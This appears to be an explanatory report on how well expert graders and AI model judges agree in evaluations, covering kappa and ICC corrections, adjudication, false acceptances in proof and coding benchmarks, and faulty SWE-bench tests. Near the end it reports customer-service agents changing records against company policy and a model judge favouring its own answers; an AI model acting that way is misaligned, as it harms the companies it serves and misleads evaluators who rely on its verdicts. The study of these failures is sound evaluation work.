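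To correct these figures for chance, we need to know how often graders gave each verdict. We assume that the system wins 45% of comparisons, ties 10% and loses 45%, which describes a system about as good as the human professionals. Two graders choosing at random at these rates would contradict each other outright in 2 × 0.45 × 0.45, or 40.5%, of cases, losing a full point each time. Exactly one of them would call a tie in another 2 × 0.10 × 0.90, or 18%, of cases, losing half a point each time. The expected loss is 0.405 + 0.09 = 0.495, so chance alone gives 50.5% agreement.

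The experts' corrected agreement is (70.8 − 50.5) ÷ (100 − 50.5), or about 0.41, and the judge's is about 0.31. The judge's agreement is 93% of the experts' agreement with one another before correction, but about 75% after it.

Both corrected values are probably too high. The 70.8% average includes weaker systems, which lost far more often than they won. If we instead assume 30% wins, 8% ties and 62% losses, chance agreement rises to about 55%, and the corrected values fall to 0.34 for the experts and 0.23 for the judge.

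The effect is much larger for a very weak system. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons. For a hypothetical system with a similar record, winning 10%, tying 4% and losing 86%, chance agreement would be 79%. A judge that always declared the human the winner, without opening the files, would agree with the experts 88% of the time.

Patwardhan and colleagues report that agreement was highest for the less capable models, and explain that these models' outputs were easier to distinguish from human work and less likely to be preferred. The first reason concerns the difficulty of the judgement, while the second is mostly arithmetic, since lopsided verdicts raise agreement whether or not anyone judges better. If corrected agreement stayed at 0.41 while the verdict shares moved from 45/10/45 to 10/4/86, raw agreement would rise from 71% to about 88%. This effect could explain part of the reported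 rise, and possibly all of it.

Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect in medicine. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, ten physicians marked five AI models' answers to 200 medical questions as correct or incorrect, with the option to abstain. Raw agreement between the physicians was highest, at 89.1%, for Gemma 3 4B, the weakest model, which got only 13.6% of its answers right. It was 82.9% for the larger and much better Gemma 3 27B. This six-point gap disappeared under kappa, which allows for how often the physicians said "incorrect". Kappa was 0.618 for the weaker model and 0.656 for the stronger one, with heavily overlapping margins of error.

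Patwardhan and colleagues use their own measure because, they write, Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are "less directly applicable here" when scores are ordinal, meaning that they have an order, with a tie in the middle. This is a fair objection to plain kappa, which would treat a win against a tie as a complete disagreement. It doesn't apply to weighted kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1968 for this kind of scale, or to alpha, which accepts any distance between verdicts. Getting from the paper's measure to alpha takes only one more step. With GDPval's own distance and the first set of assumed shares, alpha is 1 − 0.292 ÷ 0.495, which is the same 0.41.

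Raw agreement still has some merit. Kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance from how often each grader gives each verdict, but two experts who both preferred the human's spreadsheet were probably not guessing. A low kappa on a weak system may only mean that the comparisons included few close calls to test the experts' skill. Philipp and colleagues therefore also report an adjusted kappa that fixes chance agreement at 50%. For yes-or-no verdicts, however, this equals 2pₒ − 1, a rescaling of raw agreement, so the weakest model again has the highest agreement. Publishing the share of each verdict beside the raw figure would be more useful, because readers could then apply whichever correction they think is right.

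### From agreement to accuracy

Agreement can also give a rough idea of how often each expert is right. Ignore ties, suppose that every comparison has a correct answer, and let each expert find it with probability *a*, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Setting this to 0.71 and solving gives a = (1 + √(2 × 0.71 − 1)) ÷ 2, or about 0.82. An agreement rate that sounds poor is thus compatible with experts who are each right about four times in five. (It is equally compatible with experts who are right 18% of the time. The equation has two solutions, and we need some outside reason to believe that the experts do better than a coin.)

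Under these assumptions, a perfect model judge would agree with each expert 82% of the time, which is more often than the experts agree with each other. A judge can therefore exceed the agreement rate between two experts, which is commonly thought to be its ceiling, and doing so doesn't necessarily make it better than an expert.

Philipp and colleagues' data contain the same gap. The average kappa between two physicians was 0.612. It rose to 0.709 when they compared each physician with the majority verdict of the other nine, because a majority verdict contains less individual error than a single physician's. Their best model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694 against the panel's majority. The like-for-like comparison is with 0.709, which puts the judge close to the average physician, with wide margins of error. Comparing it with 0.612 would make it appear to outperform physicians.

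Estimating accuracy from agreement depends heavily on experts making independent errors. Suppose that one task in ten contains a well-presented mistake that fools every expert, so they all agree on those tasks and are all wrong. For overall agreement to remain at 71%, they must agree on about 68% of the other tasks. This implies that each expert is right on 80% of the other tasks but only 72% of all tasks, ten points lower than if all errors were independent.

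Uneven task difficulty also raises agreement, even when the experts share no blind spot. Experts tend to be right together on easy tasks and close to guessing on hard ones, so they agree more often than they would with the same average accuracy on equally hard tasks. The 82% is therefore best read as an optimistic estimate. The assumption of a single correct answer is also doubtful for many GDPval tasks, since two clients could reasonably choose different slide decks.

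### Why experts agree in one study and not in another

Reported agreement between experts varies widely. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a framework for testing whether AI models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Specialists in chemical and biological safety graded how well a model resisted in conversations where an attacker kept pressing it for dangerous information ("defence"). They also graded a separate set of answers for how usable their dangerous content was ("harm").

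In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether a package of instructions and analysis tools improved AI-written research plans. They had experts rate plans for predicting how lung cancer patients respond to immunotherapy. The authors work for AIPOCH, the company that produces the package. The physicians who graded answers for HealthBench provide a third case, with far more data than the other two.

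| Source | Experts and material | Scale | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 3 experts; 50 conversations and 50 answers | 0 to 100 | ICC of 0.91 for defence and 0.85 for harm |
| Yao and colleagues | 2 experts; 21 research plans | 1 to 7 | ICC of −0.15 for overall quality |
| *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* | 186 physicians, usually 2 per case; 29,511 cases | Criterion met or not met | No split in 77.5% of cases; kappa of roughly 0.36 |

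The kappa for HealthBench is an estimate. Physicians judged the criterion met in 77% of their verdicts, so chance agreement is about 0.77² + 0.23², or 65%. With observed agreement of 77.5%, kappa is (77.5 − 65) ÷ (100 − 65), or roughly 0.36. Answers meet some criteria much more often than others, so calculating chance agreement separately for each criterion would give a lower kappa. HealthBench reports agreement between physicians of 55% to 75%, apparently using a measure that gives the rarer "not met" verdicts as much weight as the common "met" ones.

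Yao and colleagues' two experts differed by only 0.67 points on average on a seven-point scale, so the negative ICC does not mean that they held opposite views. It was negative because the plans received nearly the same grades. Plans written without the package averaged 5.11 and plans written with it averaged 5.50, and the reported effect size implies a standard deviation of only about half a point within each group. The ICC calculation estimates how much the outputs really differ by taking the variation between their average grades and subtracting the part that the graders' inconsistency would produce anyway. When the true differences are tiny and the sample is small, the result can be negative.

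The same graders, making errors of the same size, can therefore produce almost any ICC. Suppose the graders are equally strict and their errors have a variance of 0.5. If the outputs' true quality has a variance of 5, the ICC is 5 ÷ 5.5, or 0.91. If true quality has a variance of 0.1, the ICC is 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or 0.17. This is range restriction again, now affecting agreement between experts. Range restriction doesn't make Yao and colleagues' result any more useful, because the experts' typical disagreement of 0.67 points exceeded the 0.39-point benefit the study was looking for. The study can't show whether the package helped, as its authors more or less concede.

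*FUSE* is at the other extreme. Its ICC was 0.91 even though one of its three experts was stricter than the others, giving an average defence score of 51.2 against their 62.9 and 62.1. This expert scored in steps of five and never used the top of the harm scale. An eleven-point gap would make the ICC very low if the conversations were all alike. For the ICC to be 0.91 despite the gap, the conversations' true scores must have had a standard deviation of at least about 20 points. That is plausible, since some models gave way under pressure and others held firm almost every time.

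Measured agreement also depends on the scale and the statistic. For the same fifty conversations, Jin and colleagues found an ICC of 0.91 and an alpha of 0.80 for the experts' scores, but a kappa of 0.71 for their overall verdicts. Two experts who give 58 and 62 on a hundred-point scale nearly agree, but on a yes-or-no criterion like HealthBench's, they would disagree completely if the pass mark fell between their opinions.

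The task probably accounts for some of the difference. Experts can often see whether a model gave away dangerous information, whereas their judgement of a research plan's quality depends on how they weigh its choice of data, statistics and validation. Yao and colleagues broke the judgement into parts, but their combined score for methodological quality still had an ICC of only 0.02. Training could also matter, but none of the three studies compared trained graders with untrained ones, so we cannot tell how much.

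High agreement among experts also makes a judge's failures easier to diagnose. A judge can track the experts' consensus more closely than the experts track each other, for the reason given above, although Jin and colleagues write that it cannot. Averaging three experts with an ICC of 0.91 gives a combined reliability of 3 × 0.91 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.91), or about 0.97, so a perfect judge could reach a correlation of roughly √0.97, or 0.98. Jin and colleagues' model judge had a rank correlation of 0.78 on defence and 0.63 on harm, and disagreement among the experts can explain very little of that shortfall.

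The judge's scores were also 23.8 points higher than the experts' on defence and 18.4 points higher on harm. Subtracting a constant wouldn't correct the defence scores, because the gap was 17 points for conversations the judge rated safe and 40 for those it rated unsafe. Jin and colleagues sensibly use the judge to rank models and make no claim about the models' absolute level of risk.

### Noise and differences of professional opinion

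None of these statistics distinguishes an expert's mistake from a different but defensible view. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, offers useful terms for this problem. Level noise is a steady difference in strictness, like that of the third expert in *FUSE*. Pattern noise is a difference in how people react to particular cases, as when one physician is strict about drug interactions and another about follow-up appointments. Occasion noise is a person's inconsistency with their own earlier judgement, perhaps because they were tired.

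*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* divides the variation in physicians' verdicts using these terms. The physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variation, so level noise was small. The criterion being applied accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was explained by neither. That remainder includes real differences between the answers as well as pattern noise and occasion noise, so not all of it is disagreement.

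The paper calls the 2.4% an ICC, which can be confusing because this figure is the share of variance due to the graders and should be low, whereas the ICC in *FUSE* is the share due to the outputs and should be high. The paper itself compares its 2.4% with an ICC of 0.43 between clinicians in another medical test, although the two numbers measure different things.

Only repeated grading can separate the other two kinds of noise. If a physician grades the same case twice, weeks apart, and reverses the verdict, that is occasion noise. If two physicians each repeat their own verdicts but disagree with each other, they probably hold different standards, and neither is necessarily careless. No physician in the HealthBench data graded a case twice. Research on breast biopsies gives some reason to expect a lot of occasion noise, since pathologists who re-examined samples with atypical cells repeated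 their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Some of the causes of physician disagreement that HealthBench lists are faults in the test, such as ambiguous criteria and conversations. Others, such as medical specialty and risk tolerance, are ordinary differences among competent doctors. Suppose a chatbot advises someone with mild chest pain to see a doctor within a few days. A cautious physician may mark it down for not recommending emergency care, while a colleague who sees many needless emergency visits may approve. Reading the advice more carefully won't resolve their disagreement.

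One result suggests that faults in the test cause more disagreement than medical uncertainty does. Physicians had separately labelled some prompts as missing information or ambiguously phrased, and others as involving genuine medical uncertainty. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases of the first kind, but on only 13.4% of cases with medical uncertainty alone and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. When the scenario had gaps, graders had to fill them with their own assumptions. When medicine had no settled answer, they may all have been able to recognise a response that admitted the uncertainty, whatever they believed about the treatment.

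Fixing the prompts would leave most of the disagreement in place, because these labels explained only 3.4% of its variation. Much of the rest seems to arise when an answer only partly meets a criterion. *ClinConsensus*, which compared two groups of physicians on 82,500 matched rubric decisions, describes such answers as broadly plausible but leaving something implicit, such as when the patient should go to hospital or which drugs to avoid. One physician gives credit for what the answer implies, while another requires it to be stated.

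### Adjudication and calibration sessions

Adjudication means settling a disagreement between graders after the grading, either through discussion or by asking another person. A third vote is good at removing random error. If three experts are each right 82% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right about 91% of the time. In practice the gain will be smaller, because disputed cases tend to be hard, and the third expert is less reliable on them too.

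Philipp and colleagues used this method on 3,600 further questions, with two physicians per question and a tenth physician who voted where their verdicts produced no majority. The extra vote settled 2,537 of 2,770 disputed answers, or 91.6%. A high rate was almost guaranteed, because when two physicians are split one against one, any third verdict creates a majority. The answers that stayed unsettled were largely those on which the tenth physician also gave no verdict. One person's opinion therefore decided about 14% of the 18,000 answers. If that physician was stricter than most, the supposed consensus on difficult answers is strict as well.

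When experts have a real difference of opinion, using a third vote to settle it makes the majority view look like a fact. If two of three physicians would accept the chest-pain advice, it is recorded as "correct", and a model judge that agrees with the third physician is marked wrong. Evaluators can avoid this by keeping every individual verdict. They can then score the judge separately on cases where the experts were unanimous and cases where they split, and treat only errors on the unanimous cases as clear failures.

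In calibration sessions, held before the main grading, the experts grade the same few outputs and discuss their differences until they apply the scale in a similar way. This should work well against level noise. The strict expert in *FUSE*, for example, might have started using the top of the scale after seeing how the other two used it. An analyst could get much the same effect after the grading, though, by adjusting for each expert's average grade.

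For HealthBench, a session on how strictly to grade would have barely reduced disagreement, because removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Discussing how to read the criteria, such as whether implied advice counts, might help more. But the scope for this also looks limited, since the choice of criterion explained just 4% to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

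Sessions also carry a risk that adjudication doesn't, because experts who talk before grading may adopt the view of the most senior or confident person in the room. Their agreement then rises whether or not that view is correct, and the formula linking agreement to accuracy no longer holds because their errors aren't independent. Philipp and colleagues allowed no discussion or calibration among their physicians, so their kappa of 0.612 reflects separate judgement better than a figure obtained after discussion would. It is still an imperfect measure because every physician saw the same reference answer while grading, and it excludes answers on which either physician abstained.

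An evaluator can check for this problem by having the experts grade one batch alone before the session and a fresh batch alone afterwards. Both batches should include some outputs with known faults. If agreement rises and the experts also catch more of the known faults, the session has reduced noise. If they agree more without catching more faults, they have probably just learned to grade like one another.

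## Comparing automatic scores with expert verdicts

Once experts have recorded their verdicts, an evaluator can score the same outputs automatically and count how often the two verdicts differ. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) tested model judges this way on 1,000 proofs of olympiad-style problems, each marked by experts from 0 to 7. The judges saw the problem, a reference solution and the proof. The experts gave 341 proofs a 6 or 7, which counted as a pass.

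Grayzel tested three cheap models, singly and as a panel. The counts below follow from the published rates.

| Judge | Passed by judge and experts | False acceptances | False rejections | Failed by both | Rank correlation with experts' marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 277 | 63 | 64 | 596 | 0.732 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 325 | 183 | 16 | 476 | 0.741 |
| Panel, majority vote | 311 | 107 | 30 | 552 | 0.765 |
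| Panel, unanimous vote needed to pass | 265 | 45 | 76 | 614 | 0.733 |

DeepSeek agreed with the experts on 87% of the proofs and Gemma on 80%, but a grader that failed every proof without reading it would have agreed on 66%.

DeepSeek disagreed with the experts on 127 proofs, but its false acceptances and false rejections almost cancelled out. It passed 340 proofs, one fewer than the experts, so comparing only the totals would hide nearly all of its errors. Rank correlation can miss leniency, because it depends only on the order of the marks. Gemma passed 508 proofs, about 50% more than the experts, yet its marks put the proofs in a slightly better order than DeepSeek's did.

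An evaluator therefore needs to report the false acceptance rate, the false rejection rate, the rank correlation, and the offset (the average difference between the automatic and expert scores) separately. The evaluator also needs to state the denominator of the false acceptance rate. The unanimous panel wrongly passed 45 of the 659 proofs that the experts failed, or 7%. Those 45 were about 15% of the 310 proofs the panel passed, which is the relevant figure for someone relying on a pass.

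The offset depends on the outputs as well as on the judge. If experts would pass a share *s* of a system's outputs, then

automatic pass rate = *s* × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − *s*) × false acceptance rate

DeepSeek wrongly failed 18.8% of the good proofs and wrongly passed 9.6% of the bad ones. With *s* at 34.1%, the formula gives a pass rate of 34.0%. If experts would pass 90% of a system's proofs, the same error rates give a pass rate of 74%, which is 16 points too low. If experts would pass only 10%, they give about 17%, which is 7 points too high. The measured difference between two systems is the real difference multiplied by 1 − 0.188 − 0.096, so a real gap of ten points appears as about seven. These calculations assume that the error rates are the same for better and worse systems, which an evaluator would have to check.

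Experts can find false acceptances only among outputs that passed the automatic scoring, and false rejections only among outputs that failed, so the sample needs to include both groups. An evaluator can sample one group more heavily, provided the final figures weight each group by its share of all outputs.

The sample also has to be large enough. The third panel member, GPT-OSS-120B, had the highest agreement on a first sample of 200 proofs, at 87.5%, but fell to 84.2% on all 1,000, behind DeepSeek. Because the proofs answered only 30 different problems, Grayzel checked the comparisons on random draws of whole problems as well as of single proofs.

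### Allowing for inconsistent experts

Some of the disagreement in such a table comes from the experts' own inconsistency. The earlier formula for how noise lowers a correlation also works in reverse:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(ρ₁ × ρ₂)

Here ρ₁ is the reliability of the automatic score and ρ₂ that of the expert verdicts. Suppose a model judge's scores have a reliability of 0.95, single experts' grades have a reliability of 0.60, and the two correlate at 0.55. The corrected correlation is 0.55 ÷ √(0.95 × 0.60), or about 0.73. This is an estimate of how closely the two would agree if neither contained random errors.

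The correction can easily make a bad judge look good, because the corrected correlation rises as the experts become less consistent. If the experts' reliability were 0.30, the same observed correlation would give a corrected value of 1.03, which is impossible for a correlation. An evaluator who recruited careless graders, or estimated their reliability from twenty outputs, could get such a figure for a mediocre judge. The correction also magnifies the effect of any bias that the judge shares with the experts, and it doesn't change the offset or the false acceptances.

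Correcting for the judge's own unreliability is often a mistake. If the test will use the judge once per output, the judge's random errors will affect the published scores, so the correlation should be corrected only for the experts' inconsistency. In the example, that gives 0.55 ÷ √0.60, or 0.71.

Having more experts grade the same outputs can test whether the correction was fair. Averaging three experts who each have a reliability of 0.60 gives a combined reliability of about 0.82. If the corrected value of 0.73 is right, the judge's correlation with that average should rise from 0.55 to about 0.64. If it stays near 0.55, the experts' inconsistency doesn't explain the low correlation.

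### Software tests can be too lenient and too strict

METR's studies of software patches mostly found tests that were too lenient, while OpenAI's audits mostly found tests that were too strict.

In the 2025 study that included the emoji patch, METR's agent attempted 18 real issues and passed the tests 38% of the time. Staff reviewed 15 of its patches and judged none fit to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, so this is weaker evidence against the tests than it sounds. The reviewers' verdicts matched the test results on the other eleven.

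The reviewers also recorded whether each patch's core logic worked. All eleven patches that failed the tests had faulty logic, and so did one of the four that passed. The test results matched the reviewers' verdicts on core logic for 14 of the 15 patches, but the reviewers judged none of the four passing patches fit to merge. They estimated that fixing those four would take an average of 26 minutes each, compared with the average of 1.3 hours that the projects' own developers had spent on the tasks.

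The study with maintainers, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), is much larger. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the tests, without being told who or what had written them. The five models passed the tests in about 56% of their attempts. The share that maintainers would merge was 34.9 percentage points lower on average, so the maintainers accepted roughly 37% of the patches that passed.

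Some of those rejections were noise. METR also submitted 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, which cut the average gap to 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7.

That adjustment is right if maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. In that case, an acceptance rate of 37% implies that about 54% of the passing patches were fit to merge. If maintainers also accept one bad patch in ten, the figure falls to about 47%. Other features of the study put the agents at a disadvantage. They had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback, and METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the faults. The result is therefore strong evidence about what a pass means, but much weaker evidence about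 what the models could do with feedback and better prompting.

METR also had the maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. They found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one issue. The sample is small, so the true share of issues could be as high as 19%.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) seems to contradict this. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, with at least six engineers reviewing each, and found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, the tests for a change to a program that draws diagrams of Python code import a function called `get_annotation`. The task description doesn't mention that name, so a correct solution that uses a different one fails. In another 18.8%, the tests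 checked for things that the description left out. One description describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also cover two other bugs that developers had fixed at the same time.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems in the audit. OpenAI chose problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and faulty tests are a common reason for such failures. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full 500, and the true share could be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362.

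The two organisations also used different standards for false rejections. METR counted one only if a maintainer would have merged the patch. A patch that fixed the bug but failed an over-strict test, and whose code was too untidy to merge, would count as a false rejection for OpenAI but not for METR. Maintainers turned down most of the patches that passed, so they would probably also have turned down many of the patches that fixed the bug but failed over-strict tests.

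OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, engineers judged 34.1% of the 731 public tasks to be broken, and a review by AI agents and a researcher put the figure at 27.4%. This time the faults included tests that checked too little and so passed incomplete fixes. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, more than twice the share that the agent-assisted review found.

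The best pass rate on those tasks had already reached 80.3%. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, at least ten points of that score must come from broken tasks. A model can pass a broken task because the tests miss its mistake, because it guesses an unstated requirement, or because it saw the solution in training. OpenAI found signs that GPT-5.2 had seen solutions in training when it solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning included an option that was not in the task description, along with the software version that introduced it.

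False acceptances raise a score and false rejections lower it, but the two don't necessarily cancel out. As systems improve, they make fewer real mistakes, so wrongly rejected outputs make up a growing share of their recorded failures. A test that scored weak systems too high can therefore score strong ones too low.

### Clinical answers and business advice

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 physicians compare the answers AI tools gave to questions that doctors had asked during their work. The tools were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool. Physicians saw unlabelled pairs of answers in their own specialty and compared them on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness. The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs.

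Feng and colleagues scored each system by its win difference, the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. Ties counted only towards the total number of comparisons. On accuracy, as judged by the physicians, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1.

The model judges generally picked the same winner as the physicians but ordered the other systems differently. Feng and colleagues measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.467 for Gemini as a judge, 0.267 for Claude and −0.200 for GPT-5.5. Four systems make only six pairs, so Gemini put between four and five pairs in the physicians' order on average. GPT-5.5 put between two and three in that order, slightly fewer than the three expected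 by chance.

With so few pairs, a small disagreement can lower a judge's tau considerably. The physicians barely separated Claude from Gemini on accuracy, so a judge that reverses those two loses 0.33 over a difference that may not exist. This doesn't explain GPT-5.5's poor result as a judge, because the physicians clearly ranked its answers last on all five qualities.

The judges also overstated the gaps between systems. One possible reason is that each judge is a single grader, whereas many physicians graded the answers. If 60% of physicians prefer one answer and 40% prefer the other, the win difference is 20 points. A perfectly consistent judge that agrees with the majority would choose the first answer every time, for a difference of 100 points. Its ranking would be right, but a reader would greatly overestimate how much the choice of system mattered.

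OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the survey, and about half the physicians had accounts with it, so its first-place ranking calls for caution. These ties matter less when comparing the judges with the physicians, since both saw the same answers. However, physicians who are used to one tool's style may favour it, which would bias the standard against which the judges are assessed.

On business advice, Arnal and colleagues conclude that automatic measures fall short of expert grading. But when two of their experts ranked the same six answers, their rankings had an average tau of only 0.34, so they agreed on the order of about ten of the 15 pairs. A model judge with the same tau would look poor, even though it would agree with an expert as often as another expert does.

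Over all 413 questions, the experts' average scores separated each model from the next by far more than chance would explain, and about 100 questions would usually have been enough to tell the models apart. Because averaging reduces noise, a correlation calculated across systems is usually much higher than one calculated across single answers. Evaluators should say which they are reporting, since a judge can be good enough to rank models and still be unreliable on any one answer.

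The way EuroExec selected its questions would also complicate a direct comparison. It kept only questions on which answers had checklist scores of 60% or lower from an automatic grader, Gemini Flash 3.5. Some of those low scores were probably grading mistakes, so experts regrading the same answers would tend to give higher scores even if the automatic grader was neither strict nor lenient overall.

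Error rates can matter more in one part of a test than in another. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal cancer, which starts behind the nose. The test has 17,688 criteria, each tied to one patient and one stage of care. Grading 30 models on all of them takes about half a million verdicts, which is hardly feasible without automatic grading.

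The models' average scores for decision quality ranged from 57 to 95 out of 100 for diagnosis, but only from 9 to 56 for staging, which means working out how far the cancer has spread. Suppose a grader wrongly passes 10% of bad decisions and wrongly fails 10% of good ones on both tasks. If 90% of diagnosis decisions but only 20% of staging decisions are good, about 1% of the grader's passes will be wrong for diagnosis and 31% for staging. A physician who had checked the grader only on diagnosis would trust its passes on staging far too much.

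Zhang and colleagues also varied the wording of the request while keeping the patient, the evidence and the criteria the same. Broad requests lowered the decision scores of all 30 models. Checklist-like requests raised those scores, but the answers scored lower on safety and on keeping to the evidence. A validation sample should therefore include requests worded the way users will word them.

### Proofs, biology and research papers

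Model judges tend to grade university-level proofs too generously. Gonzalez and colleagues compared marks from seven model judges with those from mathematicians, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found that several of the models gave higher marks. Claude Opus 4.5's marks were up to 0.18 higher, and Llama 4 Maverick's up to 0.36.

Llama passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the mathematicians passed 67.7% and failed 32.3%. Even if Llama passed every proof the mathematicians passed, it must also have passed another 22.5% of the total, all of which they failed. Llama therefore falsely accepted at least about 70% of the proofs they failed.

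Subtracting the average inflation from every system's score wouldn't correct the ranking. The mathematicians gave Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs an average of 0.91 out of 1, so a judge can overrate those proofs by at most 0.09 on average. Any larger inflation must come from weaker systems' proofs, and it makes those systems look closer to the best one than they are.

Grayzel's results are more encouraging, perhaps because the judges could consult a reference solution. On the sample of 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B cost $0.32 to run, compared with $32.45 for Claude Opus 4.7, and agreed with the experts slightly more often, though the difference was within the margin of error. Grayzel points to another study in which cheap judges had no reference and were about 10% less accurate than leading models. Comparing a proof with a known solution seems to need less mathematical ability than finding a flaw unaided.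 The expensive judges in Grayzel's study were still better at ranking the proofs by quality, with correlations above 0.70, compared with 0.62 to 0.68 for the cheap ones.

In biology, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic graders with the average grades of three doctoral-level biologists on 48 open-ended answers. GPT-4.1, using a plain prompt that contained the experts' rubric, was off by 12% of the scale on average, compared with 18.7% for three graders without specialist training. After the researchers allowed for differences between individual graders, the automatic grader's advantage shrank to 1.5 points and was no longer statistically significant. All 48 answers came from Mistral-7B, a small, old model, so the result is weak evidence about grading the detailed answers of current systems.

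An average error is hard to interpret without knowing how a careless grader would do. On a second biology test, which scores records of AI agents' work, GPT-4.1 with the plain prompt had an error of only 3.8%. When Dev and colleagues used software to rewrite the prompt to improve grading, four of the five models had exactly the same error, 18.8%. They were probably giving almost every record the same grade. If so, a grader could get an error below 20% on this test without reading the work.

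An automatic grader can be too lenient even when it uses an expert's rubric. In an older UK AI Security Institute project, described in *Long-Form Tasks*, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink asked models from 2024 for a plan to genetically modify petunias. An automatic grader scored each plan ten times from 0 to 10, and plans with a median score of 5 or more counted as feasible. Domain experts then graded a small subset of these feasible plans and lowered the scores of more than 70% of that subset.

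The experts followed the rubric closely and didn't add standards of their own. Much of the gap arose because the rubric required the plan to name a particular component, and the grader often accepted a generic description instead. Taking the median of ten scores removes occasional errors, but it can't correct a consistently lenient reading of the requirement. Pencharz and colleagues suggest first settling whether experts consider the name essential. If they do, the rubric should say that a generic description fails. If they don't, the requirement should be removed.

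The experts saw only plans that the grader had passed, so their check couldn't measure how often the grader wrongly rejected a plan. Pencharz and colleagues warn that this happens too, since the grader gives a low score to any valid approach that the rubric's writers didn't think of.

The evidence is thinner for AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), AI agents worked on the questions behind two research papers, and the papers' original authors rejected both results. Few people could judge the work better, because these authors know where the difficulties lie, but they may undervalue solutions that differ from their own. Independent reviews of the human and AI papers, unlabelled, would help to separate the authors' expertise from this possible bias. Two rejections are also too few to establish an acceptance rate, since they are statistically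 compatible with a true rate as high as 78%. They are still two concrete examples against assuming that agents that can do the engineering can also produce research that specialists accept.

### Self-preference, and whether a stronger judge helps

A model judge may favour answers from its own model or its close relatives. Measuring this takes more than noticing that a judge rates its own work highly, because the work may be good or the judge may be generous to everyone. A better measure is

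self-preference = (judge's score for its own outputs − experts' score for them) − (the same difference, averaged over other systems' outputs)

If a judge scores other systems' outputs 0.10 higher than experts do and its own 0.25 higher, its self-preference is 0.15. Calculating this requires experts and judges to grade the same outputs from several systems, as they did in QEDBench and in the study by Feng and colleagues.

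Feng and colleagues found strong self-preference in GPT-5.5, especially on accuracy and clinical usefulness, but the cause is less certain. GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons, and the physicians rated every system's accuracy more favourably when its answer was the longer of the two. A judge that favoured short answers would tend to choose GPT-5.5's even without recognising them as its own. To test whether length explains the result, an evaluator could ask GPT-5.5 to judge short and long answers that all came from other models.

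Feng and colleagues also pooled the verdicts of several models, but the pooled ranking had an average tau of −0.067 with the physicians' ranking, lower than Gemini or Claude achieved alone. Pooling dilutes one judge's bias only if the others don't share it, and here each judge was comparing answers that included its own. EuroExec took the simpler precaution of having a model from one company grade answers by a model from another.

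GPT-5.5 was among the strongest models available at the time, so strength alone evidently doesn't prevent a judge from favouring its own answers. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) directly tested whether stronger judges make fewer errors of other kinds. The study used tau2-bench, in which AI agents handle simulated customer requests for an airline and a shop. The test's built-in scoring compares the final state of the company's database with the correct one. A model judge reads the conversation and decides whether the agent succeeded.

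When the judge graded the same conversation twice, it repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the built-in scoring on only 56.2% of conversations. Two people then labelled 120 conversations and confirmed 11 in which the agent had changed a record against company policy, for example by cancelling a booking it should have left alone. The judge passed at least 10 of these 11, and the strongest judge Im tried passed 6.

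Giving that judge the policy document reduced the number to zero, but the judge then failed most of the conversations that the agents had handled correctly. Grayzel's panel similarly exchanged one error for the other when it required a unanimous vote. These rates are rough because there were only 11 cases, but the pattern is a good reason to test a new judge on correct work as well as on known failures.

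A simple rule that used no AI model caught all 11 failures by checking whether the database had changed in tasks that called for no change. The rule relied on the test's answer key to identify those tasks, and a company monitoring real conversations would have no such key. Still, the result suggests that these failures were easier to find in the database than in a polite conversation, so a judge may benefit more from better access to the evidence than from greater ability.

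### When an automatic score can replace experts

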